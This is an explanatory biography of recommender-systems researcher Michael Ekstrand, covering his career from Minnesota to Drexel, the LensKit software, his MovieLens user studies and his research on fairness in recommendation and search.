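# Michael Ekstrand: career and research from Minnesota to Boise State and Drexel

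## Positions, laboratories, grants and awards

Michael D. Ekstrand is an information scientist at Drexel University in Philadelphia. He studies recommender systems and search engines, particularly whether they are fair to the people they affect. He earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Minnesota in 2014, taught at Texas State University and then at Boise State University, and moved to Drexel in 2023. Since finishing his doctorate, he has also led LensKit, open-source software for building and comparing recommender systems.

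A recommender system is software that picks items such as films, books or news stories for a person, usually based on records of past behaviour. Netflix uses one to suggest titles, and Amazon uses one to suggest further things to buy. According to public figures collected in Boise State University's *Michael Ekstrand Receives NSF Early Career Development Award* (2018), recommendations drove 80 percent of viewing at Netflix and 35 percent of sales at Amazon. These figures give an idea of the scale, but they do not measure how much people would have watched or bought without the suggestions.

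Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which uses ratings from many people and needs no information about the items themselves, such as a film's genre or director. The system finds people whose ratings resemble a given person's and recommends what they liked. For example, if two viewers have rated the same twenty films in nearly the same way, and one has given five stars to a film the other has never seen, the system predicts that the second viewer will rate it highly and recommends it. If the ratings are incomplete or skewed, the recommendations may be too, and much of Ekstrand's research after Minnesota concerns that weakness.

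Ekstrand groups recommenders and search engines as information access systems. A search engine starts from a query and a recommender usually starts from a user's history, but both select a few items from a collection too large for anyone to look through. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan School of Information, printed in the school's *Data Science/Computational Social Science Seminar* (2022), Ekstrand gave Google, Bing, Amazon, Netflix, Apple News and LinkedIn as examples. He then asked who benefits from these systems, who bears the burdens, and whether a few people gain at the expense of many.

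### Iowa State, Minnesota and GroupLens

Ekstrand earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Iowa State University, according to Drexel University's faculty page *Michael Ekstrand*. He then earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota, in the GroupLens research group.

GroupLens takes its name from one of the earliest automated recommender systems, which John Riedl and Paul Resnick built in the early 1990s. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the team its Software System Award in 2010. The group also did much to make collaborative filtering something researchers could tune and measure. A 1999 paper by Jon Herlocker, Al Borchers, Riedl and Joseph Konstan set out a systematic way to do this, five years after the first work on automated collaborative filtering. The paper later won a Test of Time Award, according to the University of Minnesota's announcement.

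Konstan, a specialist in human-computer interaction, has for 28 years run MovieLens, a site where members of the public rate films and get recommendations. It has had hundreds of thousands of users and has been used for more than a hundred experiments, according to the University of Minnesota's *Joseph Konstan Earns ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2026). Few university groups have anything like it. A GroupLens student with a new idea could test it on stored ratings and then with people who had come to the site to find a film. Unlike colleagues who treat recommendation as a business or AI problem, Konstan thinks it is not very useful to infer people's interests from their data and offer them more of the same. He would rather know whether a system can show people better things than they would have found on their own, which is harder to measure.

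Ekstrand's dissertation, *Towards Recommender Engineering* (Ekstrand, 2014), reflects his training in that school. Konstan is named on the title page, and Ekstrand thanks both Konstan and Riedl as advisors in the acknowledgements. Riedl had died in 2013, and Ekstrand dedicated the work to his memory. Martijn Willemsen, a researcher who later chaired the field's main conference, taught Ekstrand how to measure reliably what people think. Sean McNee, a GroupLens alumnus, told him to unit test his research code, which means checking each small part of a program automatically. Four grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the dissertation, which combined software, experiments on stored ratings and a study of MovieLens users.

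### Texas State, Boise State and PIReT

After Minnesota, Ekstrand spent two years as an assistant professor at Texas State University. He joined the computer science department at Boise State University in 2016. He was an assistant professor there when he received the NSF award in 2018, and UMSI still introduced him by that title in March 2022. Boise State's *Meet Michael* calls him an associate professor. Drexel has listed him as an assistant professor since 2023.

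At Boise State, Ekstrand and Sole Pera co-directed the People and Information Research Team, or PIReT (pronounced "pirate", according to IVADO's *Michael Ekstrand*). Its members worked on recommender systems, information retrieval (the science behind search engines) and how people interact with both.

Pera had come to Boise State in 2014, directly after a doctorate at Brigham Young University on recommending reading material to schoolchildren and advanced readers. She specializes in search and recommendation for groups that ordinary tools serve badly, especially children. A child searching for a school assignment may misspell the query, type a whole sentence, or get back a page written for adults. At Boise State, Pera co-led the Child Adaptive Search Tool, an NSF-funded project for such users. Ekstrand's work on recommenders had begun with algorithms and their evaluation. Their interests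 meet in the question of which users are badly served by a system that does well on average.

Boise State promoted Pera to associate professor with tenure in 2019, and she has since moved to Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. *Not Just Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues, 2024) lists Ekstrand at Drexel, Pera at TU Delft and the other two authors at Spotify.

### The CAREER award

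In 2018, Ekstrand received a five-year grant of about $482,000 from the NSF's Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER) for a project on error and bias in recommender systems. It was his largest personal grant while at Boise State. CAREER is the NSF's most prestigious award for early-career academics, and it funds teaching and outreach as well as research.

Researchers usually test a recommender offline, by taking stored records of what people bought, read or rated, hiding some of each person's choices, and checking whether the software recommends them. Items that a person has no record of choosing serve as decoys, which a good recommender should avoid. But people choose only among things they have come across. If the software suggests a novel that a reader would have loved but never heard of, the test wrongly treats the novel as a decoy and counts the suggestion as a mistake. Popular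 items turn up often among the hidden choices, so a recommender that sticks to bestsellers can score well while using very little information about each person. These tests may therefore favour software that suggests things people already know about.

Stored records cannot show what people would have liked. *CAREER*, Boise State University's public description of the project, sets out a plan to get around this by simulation. The researchers would invent users whose tastes they knew in full, make assumptions about how such users come to buy and rate things, and generate the kind of incomplete data that real services hold. They would then run the usual tests and see how far the scores differed from the truth. Because the answer depends on the assumptions, the team planned to try several sets of them and to calibrate the simulations against real data on books, research papers, music and films.

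The project also examined how recommenders handle imbalanced data. By resampling existing datasets, the team could change the mix of items or users and see whether each algorithm reduced an imbalance, passed it on or made it worse. The simulations were also to run over time, because recommendations influence what people choose next, and those choices become the data for the next round. Boise State's announcement mentioned discrimination by age, gender or ethnicity as possible results. It also mentioned "filter bubbles", the narrowing of what a person sees as a system learns their habits, and left open whether recommenders worsen them or break them up.

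Ekstrand called the grant "a major investment in my whole program of research and education". Boise State's doctoral programme in computing was new, and the grant would pay for his first doctoral student as well as his next few years of research and teaching. He said he had previously studied how well a system meets the needs of individual users, and now wanted to study how systems interact with the data users provide collectively and with society at large. This led to the research on fairness that occupied his later years at Boise State.

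Ekstrand designed part of the proposal's outreach with the Meridian Library District, near Boise. Librarians often have to explain to the public how search engines and recommenders affect what they find. Daniel Kluver, a friend from the GroupLens lunch table, had helped with preliminary results, and Pera had commented on drafts. The planned collaborators included Nick Seaver of Tufts University. The project ran from August 2018 to the end of February 2024, ending some months after Ekstrand moved to Drexel.

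It is the only honour Ekstrand mentions in the overview of his online *Curriculum Vitae*. Paper prizes seem to have played little part in his career. ACM RecSys' *RecSys Best Paper Awards*, which covers the field's main conference from 2009 to 2025, lists none of his papers.

### Drexel and INERTIAL

Ekstrand joined Drexel's College of Computing and Informatics (CCI) in the autumn of 2023 as an assistant professor of information science. *Drexel CCI Welcomes Seven New Faculty Members in Fall 2023* (2023) lists him among the new faculty. The move from a computer science department to an information science department suited his work well enough, since by then it drew on statistics and human-computer interaction as much as on algorithms.

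Ekstrand set up his own laboratory there, the Impact, Novation, Effectiveness, and Responsibility of Technology for Information Access Lab (INERTIAL), also called the INERTIA Laboratory on its site. The laboratory launched the site and welcomed its first two doctoral students on 23 September 2024. It studies information access technology in general, and its stated aim is to make that technology more useful, effective and socially beneficial. Outside the laboratory, Ekstrand is one of the principal investigators of POPROX, an NSF-funded news recommendation service that researchers share to run experiments with real readers, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *Michael Ekstrand*.

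The college he joined no longer has its old name. Drexel created it in 2013 by combining its information school with the computer science department and a programme in computing and security technology. In August 2025 the provost, Paul Jensen, told staff in *Announcing New College Name & Integration Milestones* (2025) that Drexel was merging the college with the College of Engineering and the School of Biomedical Engineering, Science and Health Systems. The three would become schools within a single College of Engineering and Computing, with the merger complete by September 2026.

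The name changed again before the process was over. In June 2026 the Howley Foundation, the charity of Drexel trustee Nick Howley and his family, pledged $112.6 million, the largest pledge in the university's history. The merged body is now the Nick Howley College of Engineering and Computing, and the old computing college is now its School of Computer and Information Sciences (Drexel University, *SCIS News Bytes*, 2026). Drexel used both names in its news that autumn (Drexel University, 2026). Older biographies of Ekstrand that place him in the College of Computing and Informatics refer to the same post.

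### Teaching and conference service

Ekstrand's best-known teaching is the Recommender Systems specialization that he and Konstan created on Coursera, an online course platform. In January 2026 he also started a public site of notes and resources for practical data science.

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the volunteers who run them have considerable influence over what a field pays attention to. The main conference for recommender systems is ACM RecSys. *Thank You for Your Service!* (2026), a survey of everyone who has served as a chair there, counts 289 people, of whom 180 served once. Ekstrand held seven chair posts between 2012 and 2026, tying him with three others for fifth place. The count measures willingness to do the work, and its compiler warns against reading it as a ranking of researchers.

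Ekstrand and his Boise State colleague Pera were the general chairs of SIGCHI's *RecSys 2018*, the field's main meeting, held in Vancouver that October. It was his first large organizing role and probably the most demanding of the seven. He was a program chair in 2022, sharing responsibility for choosing the papers, and has twice helped to run the doctoral symposium. He also sits on the executive committee of the conference's steering committee and on the editorial board of the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*.

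The twentieth conference, held in Minneapolis in 2026, brought several of these people back together. Konstan was one of its general chairs and Pera helped to organise its women's events, according to ACM RecSys' *Committees*. Ekstrand and Ludovico Boratto of the University of Cagliari were its reproducibility chairs. Ekstrand had begun LensKit as a student to make experiments reproducible, so that other researchers could repeat them and get the same results.

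Ekstrand's service also includes work on fairness. He helped to organise a series of workshops on responsible recommendation, called FATREC and later FAccTRec after the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which changed its own short name from FAT* to FAccT. He ran the 2018 workshop with Toshihiro Kamishima and a third organiser, who recalled it in IntoTheMinds' *Overview of RecSys 2018 at EBU conference on artificial intelligence* (2018). He was also involved in FACTS-IR, a similar workshop for information retrieval, and in the fairness track at TREC, a long-running exercise in which research teams test their search systems on the same tasks and compare results. Such a track is useful for a new topic because researchers have to agree on what they are measuring.

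In 2018 Ekstrand thanked the FAT* (later FAccT) community for welcoming his work, and he served on its Executive Committee from 2020 to 2023. Drexel University's *Michael Ekstrand, PhD* credits him as a co-author of an early statement by a professional organisation of researchers on the risks of AI.

His most recent workshop is *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*, which Mitra, Mckay and colleagues, including Ekstrand, proposed for the 2026 SIGIR conference, the main one for information retrieval. The workshop's topic is resisting "corporate and authoritarian capture" of the platforms through which people find information, and they planned to have the participants draft a manifesto.

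## Minnesota research: LensKit and the comparison of recommendation algorithms

In 2011 it was hard to tell whether a new recommendation algorithm was better than the old ones. Researchers ran different tests, reported different scores, and often left out details others needed to rebuild their algorithms. In *Rethinking the recommender research ecosystem*, Ekstrand, Ludwig and colleagues (2011) complained that people were wasting time rewriting well-known algorithms and sometimes missing key details of the originals. A new method could then look good because its inventor had compared it with a poor copy of an old one. Ekstrand and his colleagues wanted researchers, with few exceptions, to publish working code in a standard framework, along with the tests that produced their results. They offered LensKit as that framework.

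In his 2014 dissertation, Ekstrand made this part of a larger plan he called recommender engineering. The aim was to design recommenders from known principles, without running new experiments for every application. Someone building a service for job adverts, for example, would work out what its users and owners needed. They would then look at the properties of job adverts, such as how many a typical person reads, and choose an algorithm known to suit them. A future *Handbook of Recommender Engineering* would provide the guidance. In 2014 researchers knew that recommendation worked but had little idea why one technique suited a task better than another. Ekstrand thought the handbook was at least ten years away, and that people's behaviour might prove too noisy for anyone to write it.

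### How LensKit works

Ekstrand and his colleagues started LensKit in 2010 and wrote it mainly in Java. By 2014 it had about 44,000 lines of code and 12 contributors.

LensKit builds each algorithm from interchangeable parts. The central part is the item scorer, which gives each item in a set a score for a particular person. Other parts turn those scores into predicted ratings or a ranked list. The scorer itself has smaller parts, such as one that measures how similar two films are and another that corrects for films that everyone rates highly. A researcher with a new idea about similarity can replace that one part and keep the rest. A typical algorithm has a dozen or more parts, too many to connect comfortably by hand, so Ekstrand and Michael Ludwig wrote a second program, Grapht, to assemble them.

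All the algorithms share one data model of users, items and events. An event is anything a person does with an item, such as rating a film or playing a song, and can include a timestamp. In principle, the same algorithm can work from star ratings or play counts, though by 2014 the team had finished the code only for rating events.

Item-based collaborative filtering shows how the parts work together. It predicts a person's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films, where two films count as similar if the same people tend to like both. Suppose a user has rated two such films, giving one 5 stars and the other 3. Their similarities to the new film are 0.8 and 0.2. LensKit multiplies each rating by its similarity, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the similarities:

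(0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 4.6

LensKit usually adjusts the ratings first by subtracting each film's average. Suppose the first film averages 4 stars among all users, the second 3.5 and the new one 3.2. The user rated the first film 1 star above its average and the second half a star below. The weighted average of those differences is 0.7, and adding it to the new film's average gives a prediction of 3.9. Both calculations are item-based collaborative filtering and use the same ratings and similarities, so other researchers can't reproduce an author's numbers unless the author says which one they used.

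LensKit's evaluator runs an offline test to compare how well the two versions predict ratings. It usually splits the users into five groups. For each group, it sets aside some of each person's ratings, trains the algorithm on all the other ratings, predicts the hidden ones and compares the predictions with the actual ratings. If the user above gave the new film 4 stars, the first prediction is off by 0.6 and the second by 0.1. The mean absolute error is the average of such errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, so large errors count for more. Errors of 0.6 and 1.4 stars give a mean absolute error of 1.0 and an RMSE of about 1.08.

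### Repeating old experiments

Ekstrand and his colleagues used LensKit to repeat a 2002 study of user-based collaborative filtering, which relies on people with similar tastes. The original researchers had found the Pearson and Spearman correlations equally good for measuring similarity. On the same 100,000 MovieLens ratings, Ekstrand found that Pearson was consistently better. The team tried several settings but never matched the original figures exactly, even though two of the study's three authors, Konstan and Riedl, were Ekstrand's advisors.

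They also used LensKit to test a complaint from Xavier Amatriain's 2011 blog post "Recommender Systems: We're doing it (all) wrong". Ratings put films in order, but they do not measure how much better one is than another. A person who gives three films 3, 4 and 5 stars may like the last far more than the other two. RMSE and many algorithms treat the gaps as equal. Ekstrand scored the algorithms again with a measure that only rewards putting a user's higher-rated films first, and their relative performance hardly changed. This is some evidence that the false assumption did little damage in practice. But Ekstrand pointed out that all the algorithms might share the fault, or it might only show up in studies with real users.

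Changing the task made more difference. When the algorithms had to pick each user's hidden films out of a set that also held 100 random decoys, the best number of similar films to use changed considerably. So a recommender tuned to predict ratings may not be the best one for making lists. But Ekstrand was reluctant to rely on list tests because they count an unrated film as a bad one, a weakness that later led to the CAREER project. One common score is 1 if the first film on the list is a known favourite and 0.5 if the favourite comes second, so a recommender that puts an unrated film first and the favourite second loses half its score.

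### Whether algorithms fail on the same ratings

Ekstrand used ten million MovieLens ratings to test whether recommendation algorithms all make the same mistakes. If they did, a handbook for choosing between them would be of little use. He hid a fifth of each person's ratings and counted a prediction as correct if it was within half a star, because users are likely to notice a larger error. The final comparison covered 44,614 users with enough hidden ratings.

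The five methods were item-based filtering, user-based filtering, a simple prediction from average ratings, a text search that matched films by title, genre and tags, and matrix factorization. Matrix factorization reduces the table of ratings to a short list of numbers for each user and each film, then combines a user's list with a film's list to predict a rating.

The item-based method did best, with 53.0 percent of its predictions correct. User-based filtering got a further 8.1 percent right that the item-based method had missed. Text search then added 4.3 percent, matrix factorization 2.8 and simple averages 1.0, so at least one of the five was right 69.2 percent of the time. Matrix factorization alone was nearly as accurate as the item-based method, at 52.5 percent, but added little to it because the two tended to miss the same ratings. It complemented text search better, and at least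 one of those two was right 61.9 percent of the time.

These combined figures are upper limits because they count a success whenever any method is right, while a real service has to choose a method before the answer is known. Part of the gain is also luck, since five different guesses are more likely than one to include a close one.

Ekstrand then tried to predict from a user's past ratings whether the item-based or the user-based method would suit them better. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing, and they depended on which score defined the better method. For people who had rated many films, the item-based method tended to do better on RMSE and the user-based method on correctly predicted ratings. Among all five methods, the same one was best on both scores for only 32.1 percent of users. Researchers need to agree on what makes an algorithm suit a person before they can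 write a recommender engineering handbook that matches algorithms to people. At Boise State, Ekstrand later studied whether accuracy also differs between demographic groups.

### What film viewers noticed

The next study surveyed MovieLens users directly. Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues presented it at RecSys in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), and the dissertation reports it in full. Active users who wanted to preview a new version of the site first had to compare two lists of ten films. The lists came from two different algorithms, chosen at random from item-based, user-based and matrix factorization. Of the 1,052 people who began the survey, 582 finished it. They were experienced users, with a median of 473 ratings.

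Participants gave a first impression, answered 22 questions comparing the lists, and chose the algorithm they wanted to use in future. The questions covered accuracy, satisfaction, variety, unfamiliarity, and how well each recommender understood their taste. Answers about accuracy and understanding correlated so closely with satisfaction that the researchers could not separate the three, and they kept only satisfaction in their statistical model.

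User-based filtering clearly lost to both other algorithms, by 57 votes to 144 against the item-based method and 47 to 136 against matrix factorization. The item-based method and matrix factorization were almost level, at 101 votes to 97. Standard tests would not have predicted user-based filtering's defeat, because all three algorithms were about equally accurate on the participants' recent ratings.

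Novelty explained the difference. User-based filtering recommended more obscure films, and people were less satisfied with lists full of films they didn't know. Novelty also hurt first impressions, apart from its effect on satisfaction. More varied lists made people more satisfied, and satisfaction predicted which algorithm they finally chose. Novelty had these effects even though the researchers had limited all three algorithms to the 2,500 most-rated films, about a tenth of the collection, to keep out very obscure titles.

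"Novelty" here means unfamiliarity, and people tended to find the list with more unfamiliar films less pleasantly surprising. They judged the lists before watching anything on them, so the study cannot show whether they would have enjoyed the unfamiliar films. Each person also compared only two lists, so the results cannot be used to distinguish two good algorithms from two bad ones.

### Letting users choose

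The new MovieLens then let users change their algorithm whenever they liked. In 2015, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues reported in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* what 3,005 existing users did between November 2014 and the end of March 2015. The site gave each user a random starting algorithm and replaced the algorithms' technical names with characters from role-playing games. The Peasant used simple averages, the Warrior used item-based filtering, the Wizard used matrix factorization, and the Bard used groups of films that the user picked.

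About a quarter of the users, 748 people, switched algorithms at least once. Of these, 539 settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. Most tried a few and then left the setting alone, with a median of three changes. One person switched 7,296 times, nearly two thirds of all recorded changes.

Among those who switched, matrix factorization was the most popular final choice, with item-based filtering close behind. Far fewer chose simple averages, but the site had labelled that option "non-personalized", so people may have been rejecting the label. The site described those two leading options, the Warrior and the Wizard, in the same way, as "based on ratings", so the comparison between them is fairer. People who switched were also more likely to come back after a week or more (83.4 percent, against 54.5 percent of those who didn't switch), though this may only mean that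 keen users like to try new features.

The researchers also measured how accurate, varied and popular each algorithm's recommendations were for each user. The algorithms differed on these measures, but the differences did not directly predict which one a person would choose. The accuracy test had limited data because, in more than two thirds of cases, a list of 24 recommendations contained none of the films the person had rated most recently. Offering a choice of algorithms is a reasonable alternative for a service that cannot predict which one people will prefer, at least for the quarter of users who will make use of it.

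### The Python version

The Java version of LensKit supported more than 50 publications between 2011 and 2018, as well as MovieLens and Ekstrand and Konstan's online course. Ekstrand still decided to replace it, and he openly discussed its problems in *LensKit for Python* (2018; final version 2020).

The evaluator was the main problem. Ekstrand had wanted it to follow best practice by default, to make bad tests hard to run. But researchers did not yet know what best practice was, and their ideas kept changing. When his own group began to study evaluation, they often had to write awkward code to get around the evaluator's fixed procedure. He concluded that the approach had "held our research back more than it has helped the field".

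The interchangeable parts also made it hard for users to see what the software was doing, because they described the algorithm they wanted and LensKit assembled it out of sight. LensKit had its own ways of storing data, which made it difficult to combine with other tools. Python had meanwhile become a common language for data science, with standard tools that had been missing or little known in 2010.

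In the Python version, researchers write out each step of an experiment: they split the data, train the algorithm, produce recommendations and calculate scores. LensKit has a ready-made function for each step, and researchers can replace any of them. The code is longer, but a reader can see exactly what the researcher did. LensKit now provides building blocks for experiments rather than for algorithms, as the Java version did. This gives up some of the original protection against mistakes, since researchers can make an error in any step they change.

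More recently, the project has begun to address the poor comparisons that Ekstrand complained about in 2011. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) describes ongoing work on the LensKit Codex, a public collection of test results and good settings for common algorithms on a range of datasets. Researchers can use the Codex to compare a new method with a well-tuned old one without repeating the tuning, which saves energy and avoids mistakes.

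### Still doing it wrong

The rest of that 2025 paper is much less hopeful. Alan Said of the University of Gothenburg wrote it with Pera and Ekstrand for a workshop at RecSys, and the title refers to Amatriain's post. They argue that researchers have moved from predicting ratings to ranking items, and from simple algorithms to neural networks, but still chase small gains on old data. Most tests still measure only whether a system can find items that people had already found.

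Said and colleagues cite a review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32 percent of papers used a single measure and nearly half used a single dataset, even though evaluation was their subject. Different software packages can also give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, and the comparisons they cite include one between LensKit and RecBole. Sometimes the variation is larger than the improvement a paper claims. Publishing code, the main remedy proposed in 2011, lets others rerun an experiment, but the result may still depend on arbitrary choices in the experiment.

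They also list some newer faults. Researchers rarely report how much energy their models use. They adopt large language models that may have memorised the public datasets used to test them, and treat fairness as something to measure after building a system. The authors also say that reviewers have objected to their studies of people or evaluation because the work did not improve an algorithm.

They propose more varied datasets, full reporting of methods and computing resources, and tests of whether recommendations benefit people. They want researchers to state a system's human or social goal and how uncertain their data are. They recognise that this work is slower and more expensive, and point to shared services such as POPROX that make it easier.

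The paper is deliberately provocative, and some of it is hard to reconcile with Ekstrand's earlier results. It repeats Amatriain's complaint about ratings, but Ekstrand had found in his own test that a ranking measure left the order of the algorithms almost unchanged. The criticism of testing on old data is stronger, and the MovieLens studies support it because users responded very differently to three algorithms with similar accuracy scores. The authors also warn that stronger baselines, meaning better versions of the old methods used for comparison, will not fix the field's basic problems. The LensKit Codex supplies such baselines, which can make comparisons fairer but cannot show whether the winning system helps anyone.

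Ekstrand's ten-year timeframe for the handbook had passed by then. The three authors quote a 2004 complaint by Konstan and others that nobody had brought together what was known about evaluating collaborative filtering. They do not think the field is much closer to doing so now.

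## Boise State research: measuring whom a recommender serves

In his Minnesota experiments, Ekstrand mostly asked which algorithm did best on average. But if a film service works well for 90 users and badly for 10, its engineers can raise the average by improving recommendations only for the 90. At Boise State, Ekstrand and his colleagues in PIReT began to ask who benefits from a recommender, considering both the people who use it and the people who make the items it recommends. The CAREER award later helped fund this work.

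### Who, how and where

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) surveyed the research on this question in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*. They sorted problems by whom a system may harm, how, and where in the system the harm begins.

The two groups with most at stake are consumers, who use a system, and providers, who make or supply the items. Consumer fairness means serving different groups of users equally well, so a job site is unfair if it shows women worse listings than men with the same qualifications. Provider fairness means giving the people behind the items a fair share of attention. When two novels suit a reader equally well, a bookshop's site is unfair to the lesser-known author if it always lists the famous author's novel first. The same person can be a consumer when looking through job adverts and a provider when a recruiter searches for candidates.

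Other people can be harmed too. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men gives a false picture of who does that job or could do it. A food-delivery app that recommends restaurants also affects which drivers get difficult trips and poor tips.

Some of these harms are distributional, meaning that people get less of something useful, such as good results or attention. Others are representational, such as listing an author under the wrong gender. Either kind can start almost anywhere in the system. A job site may learn from a collection of CVs written mostly by men, or misinterpret the queries of one group of users. It may also learn from clicks that its own rankings helped produce. An item that is slightly more relevant goes to the top and gets more clicks, which then help keep it there.

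Most earlier research on fair algorithms dealt with decisions such as loans. A bank can approve two equally good applicants, but a ranking has only one first place. But a recommender ranks items repeatedly, so it can put a different item first next time.

Good results for users are not scarce in the same way, because giving one person a good list takes nothing from anyone else. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore warn against closing a gap between users by making the better results worse. They suggest finding out what goes wrong for the badly served group and giving that work priority.

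### Accuracy by age and gender

*The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017) found that several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant groups of users. The full study, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), reported more complicated results.

The team trained collaborative filtering algorithms on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Both sources include some users' ages and genders. In the MovieLens data, women make up about 28 percent of users and people under 18 about 4 percent. The researchers ran offline tests, in which they hid some items from the algorithms and scored the recommendation lists with nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for hidden items near the top. If there is only one hidden film, a list scores 1 for putting it first, 0.63 for putting it second and 0.5 for putting it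 third. The researchers averaged the scores separately for each demographic group.

Recommendation accuracy differed significantly between men and women and, in some of the data, between age groups. The group that got more accurate recommendations varied, and it was not always the larger one.

The team tested two possible causes. The first was that one group might get better recommendations because its members rated more films, so the algorithms had more data about each of them. This did not explain the differences. The second was that the algorithms had more data from one gender to learn from. When the researchers resampled the training data to represent men and women equally, the gap between them shrank substantially. The experiment suggests that the imbalance caused much of the gap.

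Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) repeated and extended the study in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*. They found that accuracy fell steadily for older users, was lower for women than for men, and was higher for people from countries with more users in the data. How much people used the service and how popular their choices were also strongly predicted how well the algorithms worked for them.

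Some of the gap in that last result may come from the test, because offline tests favour popular items and so may give higher scores to groups with popular tastes. A lower score also does not prove that a group is less satisfied.

The 2022 survey compares this work with a 2017 study by Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, which found that a search engine satisfied older users better than younger ones. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared only similar queries, because younger users had been asking harder questions. Younger users were still getting worse results overall, but the engineers now knew which queries to work on.

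### Books by women, from catalogue to recommendation

Ekstrand's main study of providers tracked books by women from the library catalogue to the recommendations readers received. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) reported the first version in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, and Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) published a longer one under the same title.

In an August 2019 preprint of the longer version, Ekstrand and Kluver combined six public datasets. Three held readers' records, from Amazon, the book-sharing site BookCrossing and the reading site GoodReads. The others supplied the book authors' names and, where libraries had recorded it, their gender. Ekstrand and Kluver drew 1,000 people with at least five books by authors of known gender from each set of readers' records, and used LensKit to make 50 recommendations for each.

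The table gives the percentage of books by women at each stage, leaving out books whose author's gender is unknown. The algorithms here ignored how many stars a reader gave and counted any recorded action, such as rating a book or adding it to a shelf, as a sign of interest.

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different books in the data | 30.6 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| Readers' ratings and other actions | 38.9 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
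| Average for the sampled readers | 39.4 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Item-based recommendations | 36.5 | 45.4 | 49.1 |
| User-based recommendations | 40.1 | 39.3 | 42.2 |
| Matrix factorization recommendations | 39.8 | 40.6 | 43.7 |

Women wrote 22.7 percent of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue, which stands in for all published books. (The 2018 paper gave 29.2 percent, but that is the ratio of books by women to books by men. The share calculated from its counts is 22.6 percent.) Readers therefore chose women's books more often than if they had picked from the catalogue at random.

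This does not necessarily mean that readers prefer women's books. The catalogue contains many old books from periods when few women were publishing. According to Book Riot, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that women's share of new books in the US rose from 20 percent in the 1970s to more than half by 2020. People who mostly read recent books will therefore read more women than the catalogue average, even if they have no preference for women's books.

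On average, the algorithms stayed close to the mix of male and female authors that readers already had, and none consistently favoured either. Of the three algorithms, the item-based method recommended the fewest women on Amazon and the most on the other two sites. In the 2018 paper, matrix factorization trained on BookCrossing recommended only 13.4 percent women, but it was barely working, as its 50,000 recommendations to 1,000 people included only 140 different books. The longer study used another version of matrix factorization, which recommended 40.6 percent women.

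The averages also don't show how recommendations vary between readers. For each algorithm, the researchers fitted a line relating the share of a reader's books written by women to the share in the recommendations. On the 2018 figures for Amazon, a reader with 80 percent of books by women would typically get about 78 percent from the item-based method if it ignored star ratings, and about 56 percent if it used them. For a reader with 50 percent, the figures were about 52 percent without the ratings and 41 percent with them. The same algorithm can therefore closely match a reader's existing balance or recommend a larger share of books by men, depending on which data it uses.

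Ekstrand and Kluver also tried to balance the lists. Their program worked down an algorithm's ranking and skipped any book that would make the mix of male and female authors more uneven. On GoodReads without star ratings, this reduced the item-based method's accuracy by 1.7 percent, and the worst affected of four algorithms lost 7.1 percent. Matching the list to each reader's own mix usually reduced accuracy less. But the program let through every book whose author's gender was unknown, and only about a third of the GoodReads books had a known one, so it is unclear whether the complete lists were balanced.

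The researchers did not say what the right share would be. It could be an even split, the share in the catalogue or the share in each reader's own habits, and the data cannot show which is right. Most of the changes reduced accuracy only slightly, at least in offline tests, which weakens one argument for leaving the lists as they are.

### The limits of the gender records

The study took authors' genders from the Virtual International Authority File, which combines author records from libraries around the world. Library standards allow cataloguers to record non-binary identities and changes over an author's life, but the file uses only "male", "female" and "unknown". It therefore leaves out or misgenders some authors, as does any study that relies on it. Ekstrand and Kluver called this a significant problem, but went ahead because they thought they could still learn something from flawed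 data if they were open about the flaws.

They refused to guess gender from names or photographs, which they said depends on stereotypes. Other researchers have guessed from names. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback* (2021), also about book recommendations, used a service that guesses authors' genders from their first names. The study kept only guesses with at least 90 percent confidence and dropped the other authors. A high threshold makes wrong guesses less likely, but a service that can answer only male or female still cannot identify non-binary authors.

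In *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), Pinney, Raj, Ekstrand and colleagues reviewed how papers on search and recommendation use gender. Most papers treated gender as binary, even when their authors acknowledged that it is not. Some used gender to check whether a system was fair, while others used it to personalise results based on assumptions about the user. The team called for ethical uses of gender informed by gender scholarship. Fairness checks need some gender data to detect gaps between groups, but personalising results by users' presumed gender can create such gaps.

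### Sharing out attention

The author study counted the books in each list but ignored their order, which matters because people look at the top first. Fernando Diaz, Ekstrand and others dealt with this in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020).

Their method starts with a browsing model, a simple assumption about how far people read down a list. If everyone looks at the first item and half of the people who see each item go on to the next, the first three places have exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The principle is that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average over many rankings for the same request.

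Take two equally relevant books. The first two places are worth 1.5 together, so each book should get 0.75. If the system always uses the same order, one book gets 1 and the other 0.5, and each is 0.25 away from its target. The measure squares the differences and adds them:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)² = 0.125

If the system chooses the order by coin flip each time, both books average 0.75 and the score is 0, which is perfect. A fixed order can't score 0 when two items are equally relevant.

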